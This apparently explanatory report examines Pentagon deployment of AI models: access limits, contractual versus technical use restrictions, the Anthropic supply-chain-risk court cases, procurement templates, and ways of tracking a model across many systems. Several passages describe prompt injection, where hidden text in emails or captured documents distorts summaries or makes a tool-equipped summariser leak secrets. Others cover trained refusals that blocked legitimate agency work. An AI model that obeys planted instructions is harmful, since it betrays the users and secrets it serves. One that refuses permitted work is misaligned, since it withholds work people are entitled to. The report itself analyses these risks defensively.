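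Some enclaves depend on companies for their daily operation, and the one planned by CoreWeave and Leidos, which Constantin describes, probably will too. Officials therefore cannot tell who can control a service from the word "government" in its name. They can learn more by asking which organisation employs the administrators, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the model would keep running if the supplier's head office disconnected.

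The main reason to run a model on a device in the field is that it keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link. The device usually has room only for a smaller, less capable model. If that model begins to give dangerous advice, headquarters may be unable to reach it, so the soldier who carries the device needs a simple way to turn the model off and the training to know when. The device should store as little as possible, because the unit has to assume it may lose one. A model that helps a mechanic repair an engine is therefore better suited to field use than one trained on intelligence reports.

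### What the restrictions cost

GenAI.mil gives some idea of how much less useful a model becomes when its access is restricted. In September 2026 an unnamed official complained to Vincent that the platform could not work inside an email inbox and had no programming interface, which would let other software send requests to the model. The official said that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account achieved as much as four hours on government systems, though this is a single estimate and covers only one person's work. Another official in the same article was enthusiastic, and refused any product that staff had not run through AI at least once.

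The first official also said, "I can't build agents," which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that Google's Agent Designer lets all the department's staff build agents on GenAI.mil by describing them in ordinary language, and a photograph in Vincent's article shows sailors at a July training session on building them. The official may have lacked access or meant agents that can act across several systems. Many of the agents on GenAI.mil appear to do simpler work, such as summarising action items and drafting award submissions.

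Each missing feature also closes a route for attackers. Without a programming interface, an intruder with a stolen account has to type questions or automate the web page, which is slower and easier to notice than running a program that sends thousands of requests an hour. If the model cannot read inboxes, a stranger cannot give it hidden instructions just by sending an email.

But refusing every feature also creates a security risk, because it adds to the temptation to use public services, where none of the Pentagon's limits apply. If an inbox assistant saved 500 people ten minutes a day, refusing it would lose about 83 working hours daily. The platform could offer most of that benefit with less exposure by letting the model read only messages from inside the department and write drafts but not send them. A programming interface could require each request to carry a user's identity and limit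 the number of requests per hour.

Users build too many agents for reviewers to check each one. They built more than 40,000 in the first week after Agent Designer opened, when Stanley had expected a handful, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. That page, which Google sponsored, gives a total since then of more than half a million, while Stanley reported 100,000 or more in the summer. At ten minutes each, reviewing the first week's agents alone would take one person working full time more than three years. The platform therefore has to limit every agent by default, so that reviewers can concentrate on the few that need more access.

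### What an isolated network does not prevent

A network with no outside connection makes it much harder for an outsider to log in or for data to leave. It does not prevent the model from writing a false summary, because doing so breaks no access rule.

Isolation also does little against insiders, because they are already on the network. An analyst can ask the model for everything about one agent in the three compartments she can access, receive in a minute what would once have taken a week to collect, and memorise the answer. Request limits and log reviews might reveal this, but the network boundary would not. Isolation also doesn't prevent unapproved uses within the network, such as a planner asking the summariser to rank targets.

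Intelligence staff bring manipulated documents into isolated networks among captured files, intercepted messages and copies of foreign web pages. If the network has no outbound connection, an instruction hidden in a document cannot make the model send secrets to whoever wrote it, but it can still distort the model's summaries. Analysts can reduce this risk by keeping material from hostile sources in a separate collection, so that any summary that draws on it carries a warning.

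## Limiting use by contract

Network limits cannot stop some unapproved uses, such as ranking targets with the intelligence summariser. A supplier can forbid these uses in its terms and back up the terms with technical measures. How well each limit works depends on who would notice a breach and who could act on it.

### Six ways to restrict a model

A supplier might let a headquarters use its model for summaries but not for ranking targets. The table shows six ways the supplier could try to enforce that limit.

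| Limit | How it works | Who can detect a breach | Who can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The supplier's standard terms, which bind the customer if a contract adopts them | The military; the supplier only if it can see the use | Commanders; the supplier by ending the contract |
| Contract clause | A restriction that both sides negotiate | The same | The same, and in principle a court |
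| Trained refusal | Training makes the model decline certain requests | Whoever reads the logs, if the refusal fails | The developer, through training before delivery |
| Filter | A separate program scores or blocks requests and answers | Whoever receives the filter's results | Whoever runs the filter |
| Control of hosting | The supplier runs the model on servers it controls | The supplier, if the design lets it see requests | The supplier, by suspending access |
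| Cleared staff on site | Supplier employees with security clearances work beside the users | Those employees, for the work they see | Commanders; the employees can object or report |

The main difference between a usage policy and a negotiated clause is that the supplier can change its policy alone, while changing a clause requires both parties' agreement. Neither lets the supplier see what happens on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls Anthropic's policy for military customers "a purely contractual limit", because the company could not enforce it technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If Pentagon staff had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a business partner.

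A supplier that learns of a breach can end the contract or sue, but a court is unlikely to halt a military operation over a licence term. A contractual limit on use works best when a commander issues it as an order and someone checks the logs for violations.

Trained refusals work without anyone monitoring the model, but a model often cannot identify a request's purpose. The response to "Rank these 20 vehicles by importance" could serve as a repair schedule or a strike list. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

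The government version, Claude Gov, had a filter that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the filter could not block anything. Sending the scores to Anthropic would have helped it detect breaches, but would also have revealed something about secret work to a private company.

Hosting the model gives the supplier the most power over its use, but suspending access stops permitted uses, such as summaries, along with forbidden ones, such as rankings, possibly in the middle of an operation. Supplier employees with security clearances can raise a problem earlier, though secrecy rules may prevent them from telling their own head office what they saw.

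### The terms OpenAI, Google and others accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) quotes parts of the company's contract for classified networks. OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce them, it runs the model only in the cloud, controls its own safety software, assigns security-cleared engineers and researchers to the work, and keeps the right to terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms.

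The contract prohibits less than the red lines do. The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes", but the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot, a weapon that selects its own targets could pass both senior reviews and arguably comply with the clause.

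OpenAI says that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that must keep working while an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working link could still receive its targets from a model in a data centre. An official who wants to exclude that use should write the exclusion into the approval and block the connection between the model and the drone.

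OpenAI also says that later changes to law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The published wording supports this most clearly for testing, where it cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date. The White House has ordered an update of the directive, so the official should ask the department's lawyers which version governs that sentence.

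On 2 March the two sides added that staff may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. One of Anthropic's concerns was that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This would probably not breach OpenAI's clause, because the clause prohibits only intentional surveillance.

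OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the full contract and evidence of what the safety software has blocked. OpenAI issued further principles on 8 July, but these bind the Pentagon only if they become part of a contract.

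Other suppliers appear to have kept less control. According to press reports in April, Google's agreement gives the company no veto over lawful operations. The agreements that the Pentagon announced with eight companies in May are "for lawful operational use". On its own, that phrase would allow target ranking wherever the law does, and it sets no standard of accuracy. The companies may have negotiated other, unpublished terms, so an official needs to read the terms for each model used on a classified network.

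### How the Anthropic dispute began

Anthropic's restrictions caused little trouble at first. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. The military usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

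The conflict began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Hegseth's January memorandum extended the demand to all the department's AI contracts.

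Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

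The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. That order went well beyond the Pentagon's own systems and, read literally, would have stopped an army boot supplier from using Claude in its accounts department.

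### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers sensitive military information systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

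| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

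The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operational decisions, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

The evidence on the approval role is ambiguous. Michael later said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call in real time to request an exception to a restriction. The California court treated this as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy and found no evidence that the company had sought a wider role. Either way, a commander would have reason to worry about a tool that required calling a company during an attack.

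The complaint about active operations was based on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to use in active operations.

### The rulings of March and April

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision. It suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation under Section 3252. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

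The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The court described the company's side of the balance as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and it scheduled a hearing for 19 May.

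After April, one order protected Anthropic from the broader restrictions, but the designation under Section 4713 remained in force. The Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its own systems and excluding it from contractors' defence work.

### Why the final decisions differed

Lin's ruling of 27 August went against the government on most points. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252, and that the Pentagon's records did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered.

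Lin pointed to the government's own conduct. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law for companies essential to national security. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Officials later discussed cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and ruled for some agencies that had taken no part or had taken only interim measures.

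A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" to cover the way Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude, regardless of the company's motive. The majority found that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the government needed to act quickly. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

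The two readings of the statutes can both be right, because a law about adversaries who subvert systems requires hostility, while a law about any person who manipulates a product may not. The D.C. Circuit itself thought Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part.

The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin relied on the timing, the insults in the public announcements and the references to the press in Michael's memorandum. The D.C. Circuit relied on the Pentagon's years of tolerating Anthropic's advocacy and on the contract term that Anthropic refused. The findings differ partly because the cases covered different actions. Lin reviewed public announcements that affected all federal agencies and much private business, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower procurement decision.

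Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay.

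This breadth could also reduce the safety evidence the Pentagon receives, because a supplier that fears designation may hesitate to disclose which uses its model cannot handle. The majority's defenders can fairly answer that a company remains free to disclose a weakness without demanding control over the use, but its lawyers may still advise it to say less.

### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its decision on the supply chain label, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the decision turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta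 and other former national security officials supported the request.

The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). No ruling on the request appears to be public. Unless a court changes the result, the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

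The ban applies to a contractor through its contract, usually in a standard clause that prohibits using listed products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the clause covers, for example, a personnel system that uses Claude and indirectly supports defence work. A contractor in doubt can ask the contracting officer for a written answer, though some may find it simpler to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

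### Whether Anthropic could control the model after delivery

Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic denied this and told the D.C. Circuit that it has no access to the model once the Pentagon has deployed it (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). Lin found no dispute over Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model does not change and that a new version has to pass tests by the Pentagon and cloud providers before it replaces the old one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned the claim about deployed models.

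The remaining concern was how Anthropic might train future versions. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to act when needed. This is consistent with Lin's finding that the usage policy was purely contractual, because Anthropic could train refusals into its next model even though it could not enforce the policy on one it had already delivered.

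Testing can detect much of this. If a new version refused 1 percent of lawful intelligence requests, a test of 299 trials, like the summariser's, would very probably reveal it. But such a test could miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation, or a deliberately hidden change.

Every closed model carries that risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied on its distrust of the company. OpenAI's agreement leaves the supplier with more technical control, since OpenAI hosts the model and updates its filters. The Pentagon could reply that control matters more when a supplier has objected to some lawful uses. With any supplier, officials can reduce the risk by testing for refusals, keeping the approved version available and making sure staff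 can work without the model.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can hold officials to it. The head of an AI company is not elected, and the company's views may change under a new chief executive or owner. If eight suppliers each defined "mass surveillance" differently, an intelligence officer would need to know which supplier's model each tool used before starting work. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

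Anthropic argues for contractual limits partly because the developer has trained and tested the model and has seen failures that the buyer has not. Such limits are like a crane's load rating. A manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes does not claim authority over the building site, and a customer who needs to lift twenty can buy another crane. Legal limits are not enough, because a use can be lawful even if the model performs it badly. A company may also refuse to take part in something it considers seriously harmful, as long as the customer is free to use another supplier.

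The crane comparison fits the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Tests can show whether a model chooses the wrong target too often. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because a model might collect too much, which can also be tested, but partly because it believed the law had fallen behind the technology. Many people share that view, but Congress, as the elected legislature, normally decides whether to update the law. Until Congress acts, the supplier can decline to help, and the government can reasonably argue that the supplier should not decide for everyone else.

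The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier and insist on clear terms, but it gives less support to the claim that a company with openly stated restrictions is a security threat. The Pentagon's best argument for a formal exclusion is that Claude was already inside contractors' products, and ending one contract would not have removed it.

A contract could address some of both sides' concerns. It might prohibit a model from selecting targets without an operator until a joint test had shown an error rate below 0.1 percent. Both sides could check the test, so they would not have to argue about who may judge the model's reliability. The supplier could also promise not to suspend the service during an operation, while keeping the right to refuse to renew the contract. These terms would not resolve the disagreement over surveillance.

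An approving official should treat a supplier's refusal as evidence about risk, whatever the contract permits. If a developer says its model is unreliable for a task, the official should ask for the test results before approving that task, even if a competitor offers its own model without the restriction.

### The "unbiased AI" templates

The Pentagon also uses contracts to restrict how suppliers' models behave. A memorandum of 20 October 2026 gives contracting staff three templates based on an executive order against "woke AI" and a White House budget office memorandum, M-26-04. The templates provide a form for choosing the documents a supplier must provide, wording for invitations to bid, and clauses for the contract (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

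The templates apply two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a language model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate answers to favour an ideology. Purchasing offices can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but the memorandum describes compliance with the White House requirements as mandatory.

MeriTalk reports that suppliers may have to provide their usage policy, model or system documentation, user resources and a way to report suspect answers. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. These demands extend to subcontractors. Harper notes that a buyer can generally expect more information from a source closer to the original developer, so an office that buys through a reseller may get less.

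Some of this could help with safety. The depot whose supplier offered only a one-page summary of its training data could use the templates to ask for more detail, test results and a list of safeguards. Its assessor could add the answers to the security file. The usage policy would show the official whether the supplier excludes the planned use.

The templates set no maximum error rate, however, and the two principles do not directly address prompt injection, stolen weights or unauthorised actions by agents. A supplier could submit a thorough study of political bias without reporting how often the model misreads a stock report. The depot should therefore add its own questions to the request and name the tests it wants.

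If officials believe an answer breaks the principles, they can send the supplier a written notice, and the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department has legal grounds to act if the supplier doesn't correct a violation. A summary that states a probable claim as fact could arguably count as a violation, because the model is supposed to acknowledge uncertainty.

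The supplier's three-week deadline for replying suits a contract dispute better than a dangerous fault. A headquarters that produces 200 summaries a day would produce 4,200 in that time. The deadline also covers only the reply, and any repair may come later. The commander should have separate authority to stop using the model at once.

The budget office memorandum behind the templates excludes national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, for command of military forces or as an integral part of a weapon. The White House requirement therefore probably covers a drafting assistant for office work but not the intelligence summariser or the target-ranking model. A purchasing office could still use the templates' documentation requirements for those two systems, but it would have to negotiate them as its own terms and add the tests of accuracy and resistance to attack that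 the templates leave out.

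## Keeping track of a model built into many systems

Officials authorise, test and restrict one system at a time, but a useful model soon ends up in several. Suppose a brigade commander receives a plan to send out 40 trucks on Friday. The depot's model drafted the stock record, the intelligence summariser described the road as open, and a planning program combined the two. Each system has an authority to operate, and each supplier has kept to its contract. But nobody has tested whether such plans are right, because no official is responsible for all three systems.

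The errors add up even if each official's decision was reasonable. If the depot's model is wrong 4 percent of the time, the summariser 1 percent and the planning program 3 percent, and the errors are independent, about 8 percent of plans will contain at least one error. The commander might have refused a single system with that error rate.

### Outputs that cross the boundary

An authority to operate covers only what is inside the authorisation boundary. If an AI system exchanges data with a system outside that boundary, the Department of Defense's tailoring guide calls for an interconnection security agreement describing how the two interact and under what authority. The guide also calls for organisations to assess the data streams the AI depends on.

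Such an agreement mainly protects the link. It might specify the encryption and the format in which the depot sends its stock figures, but it need not include the fact that a model generated some of them. The official in charge of the planning program then sees the model's figures in the same column as figures that clerks counted by hand.

Sometimes even the basic agreement is missing. Advana, a Pentagon data repository, gathers information from 437 systems and gives staff tools, including AI, to analyse it. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (DoW OIG, 2026) found that the Pentagon's AI office had connected 78 of the 387 non-financial systems without the required agreements. Another system began supplying data in November 2021 but had no agreement until October 2024, when the audit was under way. The office also ran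 no general checks that data arrived complete and accurate, and it did not automatically tell the owners of the source systems when a transfer failed.

The office's staff had thought the requirements did not apply to every source system, and they also blamed staff shortages. Of the auditors' 12 recommendations, 10 remained unresolved when the report came out. The department wants to limit agreements to non-standard cases. Common terms for ordinary connections could save work, since someone has to review each agreement every year. The auditors replied that dropping the agreements from the office's own guidance would not remove the duty to document each connection. They would let the office omit a control that costs too much, provided it recorded the risk and showed users a banner warning that the data might be wrong.

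DoW OIG did not check whether the source systems' data was accurate, so its audit identified missing safeguards but not an error rate. The auditors examined three systems closely, and users of those systems had built their own checks. Senior leaders' staff could name few cases in which the leaders routinely relied on Advana's non-financial data.

Ordinary checks would not be enough for a model's output. A format check rejects a stock of minus 40 gearboxes but accepts 40 when the shelf holds 4. The depot's agreement could therefore require each figure produced by a model to be labeled with the model's version and measured error rate. It could also name the person the depot must tell when the model changes. The planning program's official could then decide whether a clerk has to check the shelf before the trucks leave.

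### Small changes that add up

Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require" a new authorisation, so much depends on how the authorising official judges each change. The guide tells cybersecurity staff to scan for vulnerabilities every time they add a model.

Officials can miss a growing risk when they compare a system only with how it was before the latest change. Suppose a headquarters approves its summariser in January for one collection of secret reports. It installs a new version in March and adds captured documents in May. In July the summariser gets a tool that writes to a shared calendar, and in September another headquarters gets access to that calendar. An official could reasonably find that each change barely affected the risk. By September, however, text in a captured document could make the system copy a secret into a calendar that two headquarters read, although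 nobody had approved a system that could do this.

To prevent this, the official can compare every request with the last full assessment and keep a list of changes since then. The official should also note in the list, in advance, which changes require a new assessment, such as a new source of outside text, a tool that writes or sends, a new group of users or a new mission.

A full authorisation after every change would be impractical. Croxton quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that the path from the first call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months". That includes buying the product, so reauthorising an existing system should take much less time. Even so, an office that restarted the authorisation for each new version would always be behind a supplier that released one every month. Stanley's office is testing AI to speed up approvals. Keeping a list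 of changes takes little time, but someone who understands the system has to read it.

### Evidence reused for another mission

Under reciprocity, one organisation reuses another's security assessment instead of carrying out a new one. For AI systems, the guide requires the receiving organisation to review the test results, the authorisation file, the purchasing documents, and the development process and team. The organisation must then make sure that these meet the requirements and security objectives of the new use.

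The department's leaders have pressed officials to reuse more of each other's security assessments. In a May 2024 memorandum, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, expected reuse "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great", according to ExecutiveGov. The department also has a reciprocity playbook, which the Department of War still listed in its library in July 2026. Under the playbook, a receiving official should review the file thoroughly and then try to accept the colleague's decision, unless there are compelling operational or procedural reasons to refuse, according to Industrial Cyber's *DoD CIO debuts cybersecurity reciprocity playbook to streamline system authorizations*. In another memorandum, DoD told offices to presume that other components had carried out their assessments correctly, but allowed extra tests for unusual local conditions.

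This pressure is reasonable, because 20 offices that scan the same server software will produce 20 nearly identical reports. The DoD inspector general's 2021 *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* found too little reuse of assessments. Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency reused them, but two other organisations did not. One of those two, the Defense Logistics Agency, had not made its documents available to other offices through the department's authorisation database.

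Officials can also reuse too much of a general-purpose model's file, because one model can do so many jobs. Suppose a headquarters has tested its summariser on 299 sets of typed English reports, with trained planners who had ten minutes for each summary, and found no false report about a road. Another headquarters wants to use the same model, with the same file, to summarise intercepted radio messages in Persian, with new staff who have five minutes. The server scans are still valid, but the second commander can learn almost nothing from the error rate. The official there could still approve the system in good faith, because the file is complete and the presumption of correctness concerns cybersecurity.

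The official could avoid this by judging each kind of evidence separately:

| Evidence from the first headquarters | Can the second headquarters reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the model file | Yes, if its own copy matches |
| Scans of the hosting software | Yes, for the same version and settings |
| Prompt injection tests | The attacks, but staff must run them on their own system |
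| Tests of who can read which report | The method only, because the users and compartments differ |
| Error rate for summaries | No, because the reports, staff and time limit differ |

The first headquarters can help by adding half a page on its test conditions, including the language, users, tools and model version. The second headquarters can then mark where its own conditions differ and focus its testing there. It would need a new mission test for the radio messages.

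### What each company in the chain can see

A model often reaches its military user through several companies, and each sees only part of its use. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in the developer's tests. The cloud host can see how busy its servers are but may have no access to the requests. The integrator knows what instructions its software adds to a request and where the answer appears on the screen. The military user knows the mission and may learn the outcome.

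Under existing rules, information mostly passes down the supply chain, from developers and suppliers to the armed forces. Suppliers may have to provide lists of components, report serious flaws and describe their safeguards. No published rule appears to require the armed forces to tell a developer when its model has contributed to a mistake, and secrecy often gives them a reason not to.

A developer may not know how its model is used once it is built into a larger system, as with Anthropic's Claude in the Maven Smart System. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a role, he replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at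 Iran school*, June 2026).

According to the same report, Claude and other AI tools in Maven helped US Central Command staff generate "points of interest", make decisions and work faster during the war. The command said it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This shows that Claude was part of the system used in the campaign, but not that Claude or any other model processed information about the school.

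The cause of the strike is also uncertain. The Pentagon was still investigating in June and had not publicly claimed responsibility. *AI във войната* (2026), an article on a Bulgarian news site, reports that evidence gathered by The New York Times pointed to a precision strike at the same time as an attack on a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. President Trump blamed Iran. The article also relays a claim that American forces relied on outdated intelligence, which nobody had rechecked, from when the school was part of the military compound. If so, the mistake could have happened with or without a language model.

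The New Republic's opinion column *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* alleges that the military used Claude to identify targets for airstrikes in Iran, but it offers no record that connects Claude with the strike on the school in Minab. The column also recounts how the journalist Shane Harris asked Claude about being used to select targets. Claude's answer placed the school in Tehran, a 16-hour drive from Minab, and wrongly counted all the dead as children. The answer is not evidence of how the military used Claude, because the model has no access to Maven's records in an ordinary chat.

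Amodei also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, since a human makes the final decision. That may be true of the arrangement Anthropic agreed to, but without access to the records, the company cannot check how long an officer looked at a target, what the officer saw or whether the officer could have noticed a mistake. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned about military AI, told Bloomberg that targeting could become so fast that the human decision would be little more than a "rubber stamp".

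The government could close much of this gap by keeping one record of each request through the whole chain. Maven could give each proposed target a number and store the model version, the source documents, the model's answer and the officer's decision under it. After a strike, investigators could find out within hours whether a model had handled any document about the site. If the model had misread the date of an old report, the military could describe that type of error to the developer without naming the site. The contract would have to require the integrator to keep the record, because the integrator's software sits between the user and the model.

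Some oversight of Maven takes place, but outsiders cannot judge the results. DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is classified, and its public entry shows only that one recommendation is open. It is dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the Minab strike, so it does not cover the strike. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announces the inspector general's review of AI recommendations that remain open, including this one.

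### Lists that leave systems out

Officials can trace a model only if they know where it runs. Most federal agencies must report their uses of AI for a government-wide inventory, but the Pentagon is exempt by law, according to CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). CDAO promised instead to identify uses that could affect people's rights or safety and to make sure each one followed the required risk practices.

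The Pentagon also compiles an inventory for Congress and its own leaders. In 2022 GAO found that the inventory left out classified activities and that the department had no overall plan for completing it. GAO later closed its recommendation because the department had produced a roadmap, but the roadmap doesn't show that the inventory is complete. GAO's older recommendation, for guidance on responsibilities for AI collaboration, is still open. Officials expect to finish the guidance by April 2027, five years after GAO asked for it.

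AI inventories can also include systems that are not AI. GAO checked the two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory and found that one of them was not AI, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but GAO thought the mistake raised questions about the reliability of the whole inventory.

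The Pentagon's reported total of 378 uses of AI means little unless everyone counts uses the same way. GenAI.mil could be counted once, once for each of its three models, or once for each of its agents. A single entry would show that the platform exists, but not which of its agents read maintenance records. Separate entries for every agent would be unmanageable if people had to write them all.

A bill of materials for AI would provide the missing detail. Code.mil, a Pentagon software site, includes "Machine Learning Bill of Materials" in its glossary, so the idea is known in the Pentagon, but the entry doesn't show how many offices use one. A draft NIST profile describes what a good AI inventory would contain, which National Law Review lists as models, agents, programming interfaces and their keys, datasets, built-in AI features and their permissions, and maps of how data flows through the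 whole system.

For the intelligence summariser, a record along these lines might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | When staff would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, version and file fingerprint | A researcher finds a flaw in that version |
| Standing instructions | Text and date of the last change | Summaries suddenly read differently |
| Data | Two report collections and their classification | Someone discovers a planted document |
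| Tools and keys | Search only; one key, held by the platform | An intruder steals a key |
| Destination of outputs | Planning program and daily briefing | Staff have to recall a false summary |
| Mission and tests | Summaries for planners, with the date of the last test | Someone wants to use it for ranking targets |
| Owner | A named officer and a deputy | Somebody has to stop it |

Such a record does not show that the summariser works well. It also goes out of date as soon as an integrator changes the model without telling anyone. The platform should therefore create most entries automatically from its own settings and logs, and staff should enter only the mission and the owner. The guide's advice to store models in a secure catalogue would help, since a platform could refuse to load a model that is not in it. The department should protect the combined list, because an adversary could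 use it to find the flaw that affects the most systems.

### Sixty combinations and twelve files

An army corps might have three versions of one model, A, B and C, on four platforms: an office portal, a logistics system, an intelligence platform and a planning platform. It might use them for five missions: drafting memoranda, answering questions about stock, translating documents, summarising intelligence and ranking targets. Any version could in principle run on any platform for any mission, so there are 60 possible combinations (3 × 4 × 5).

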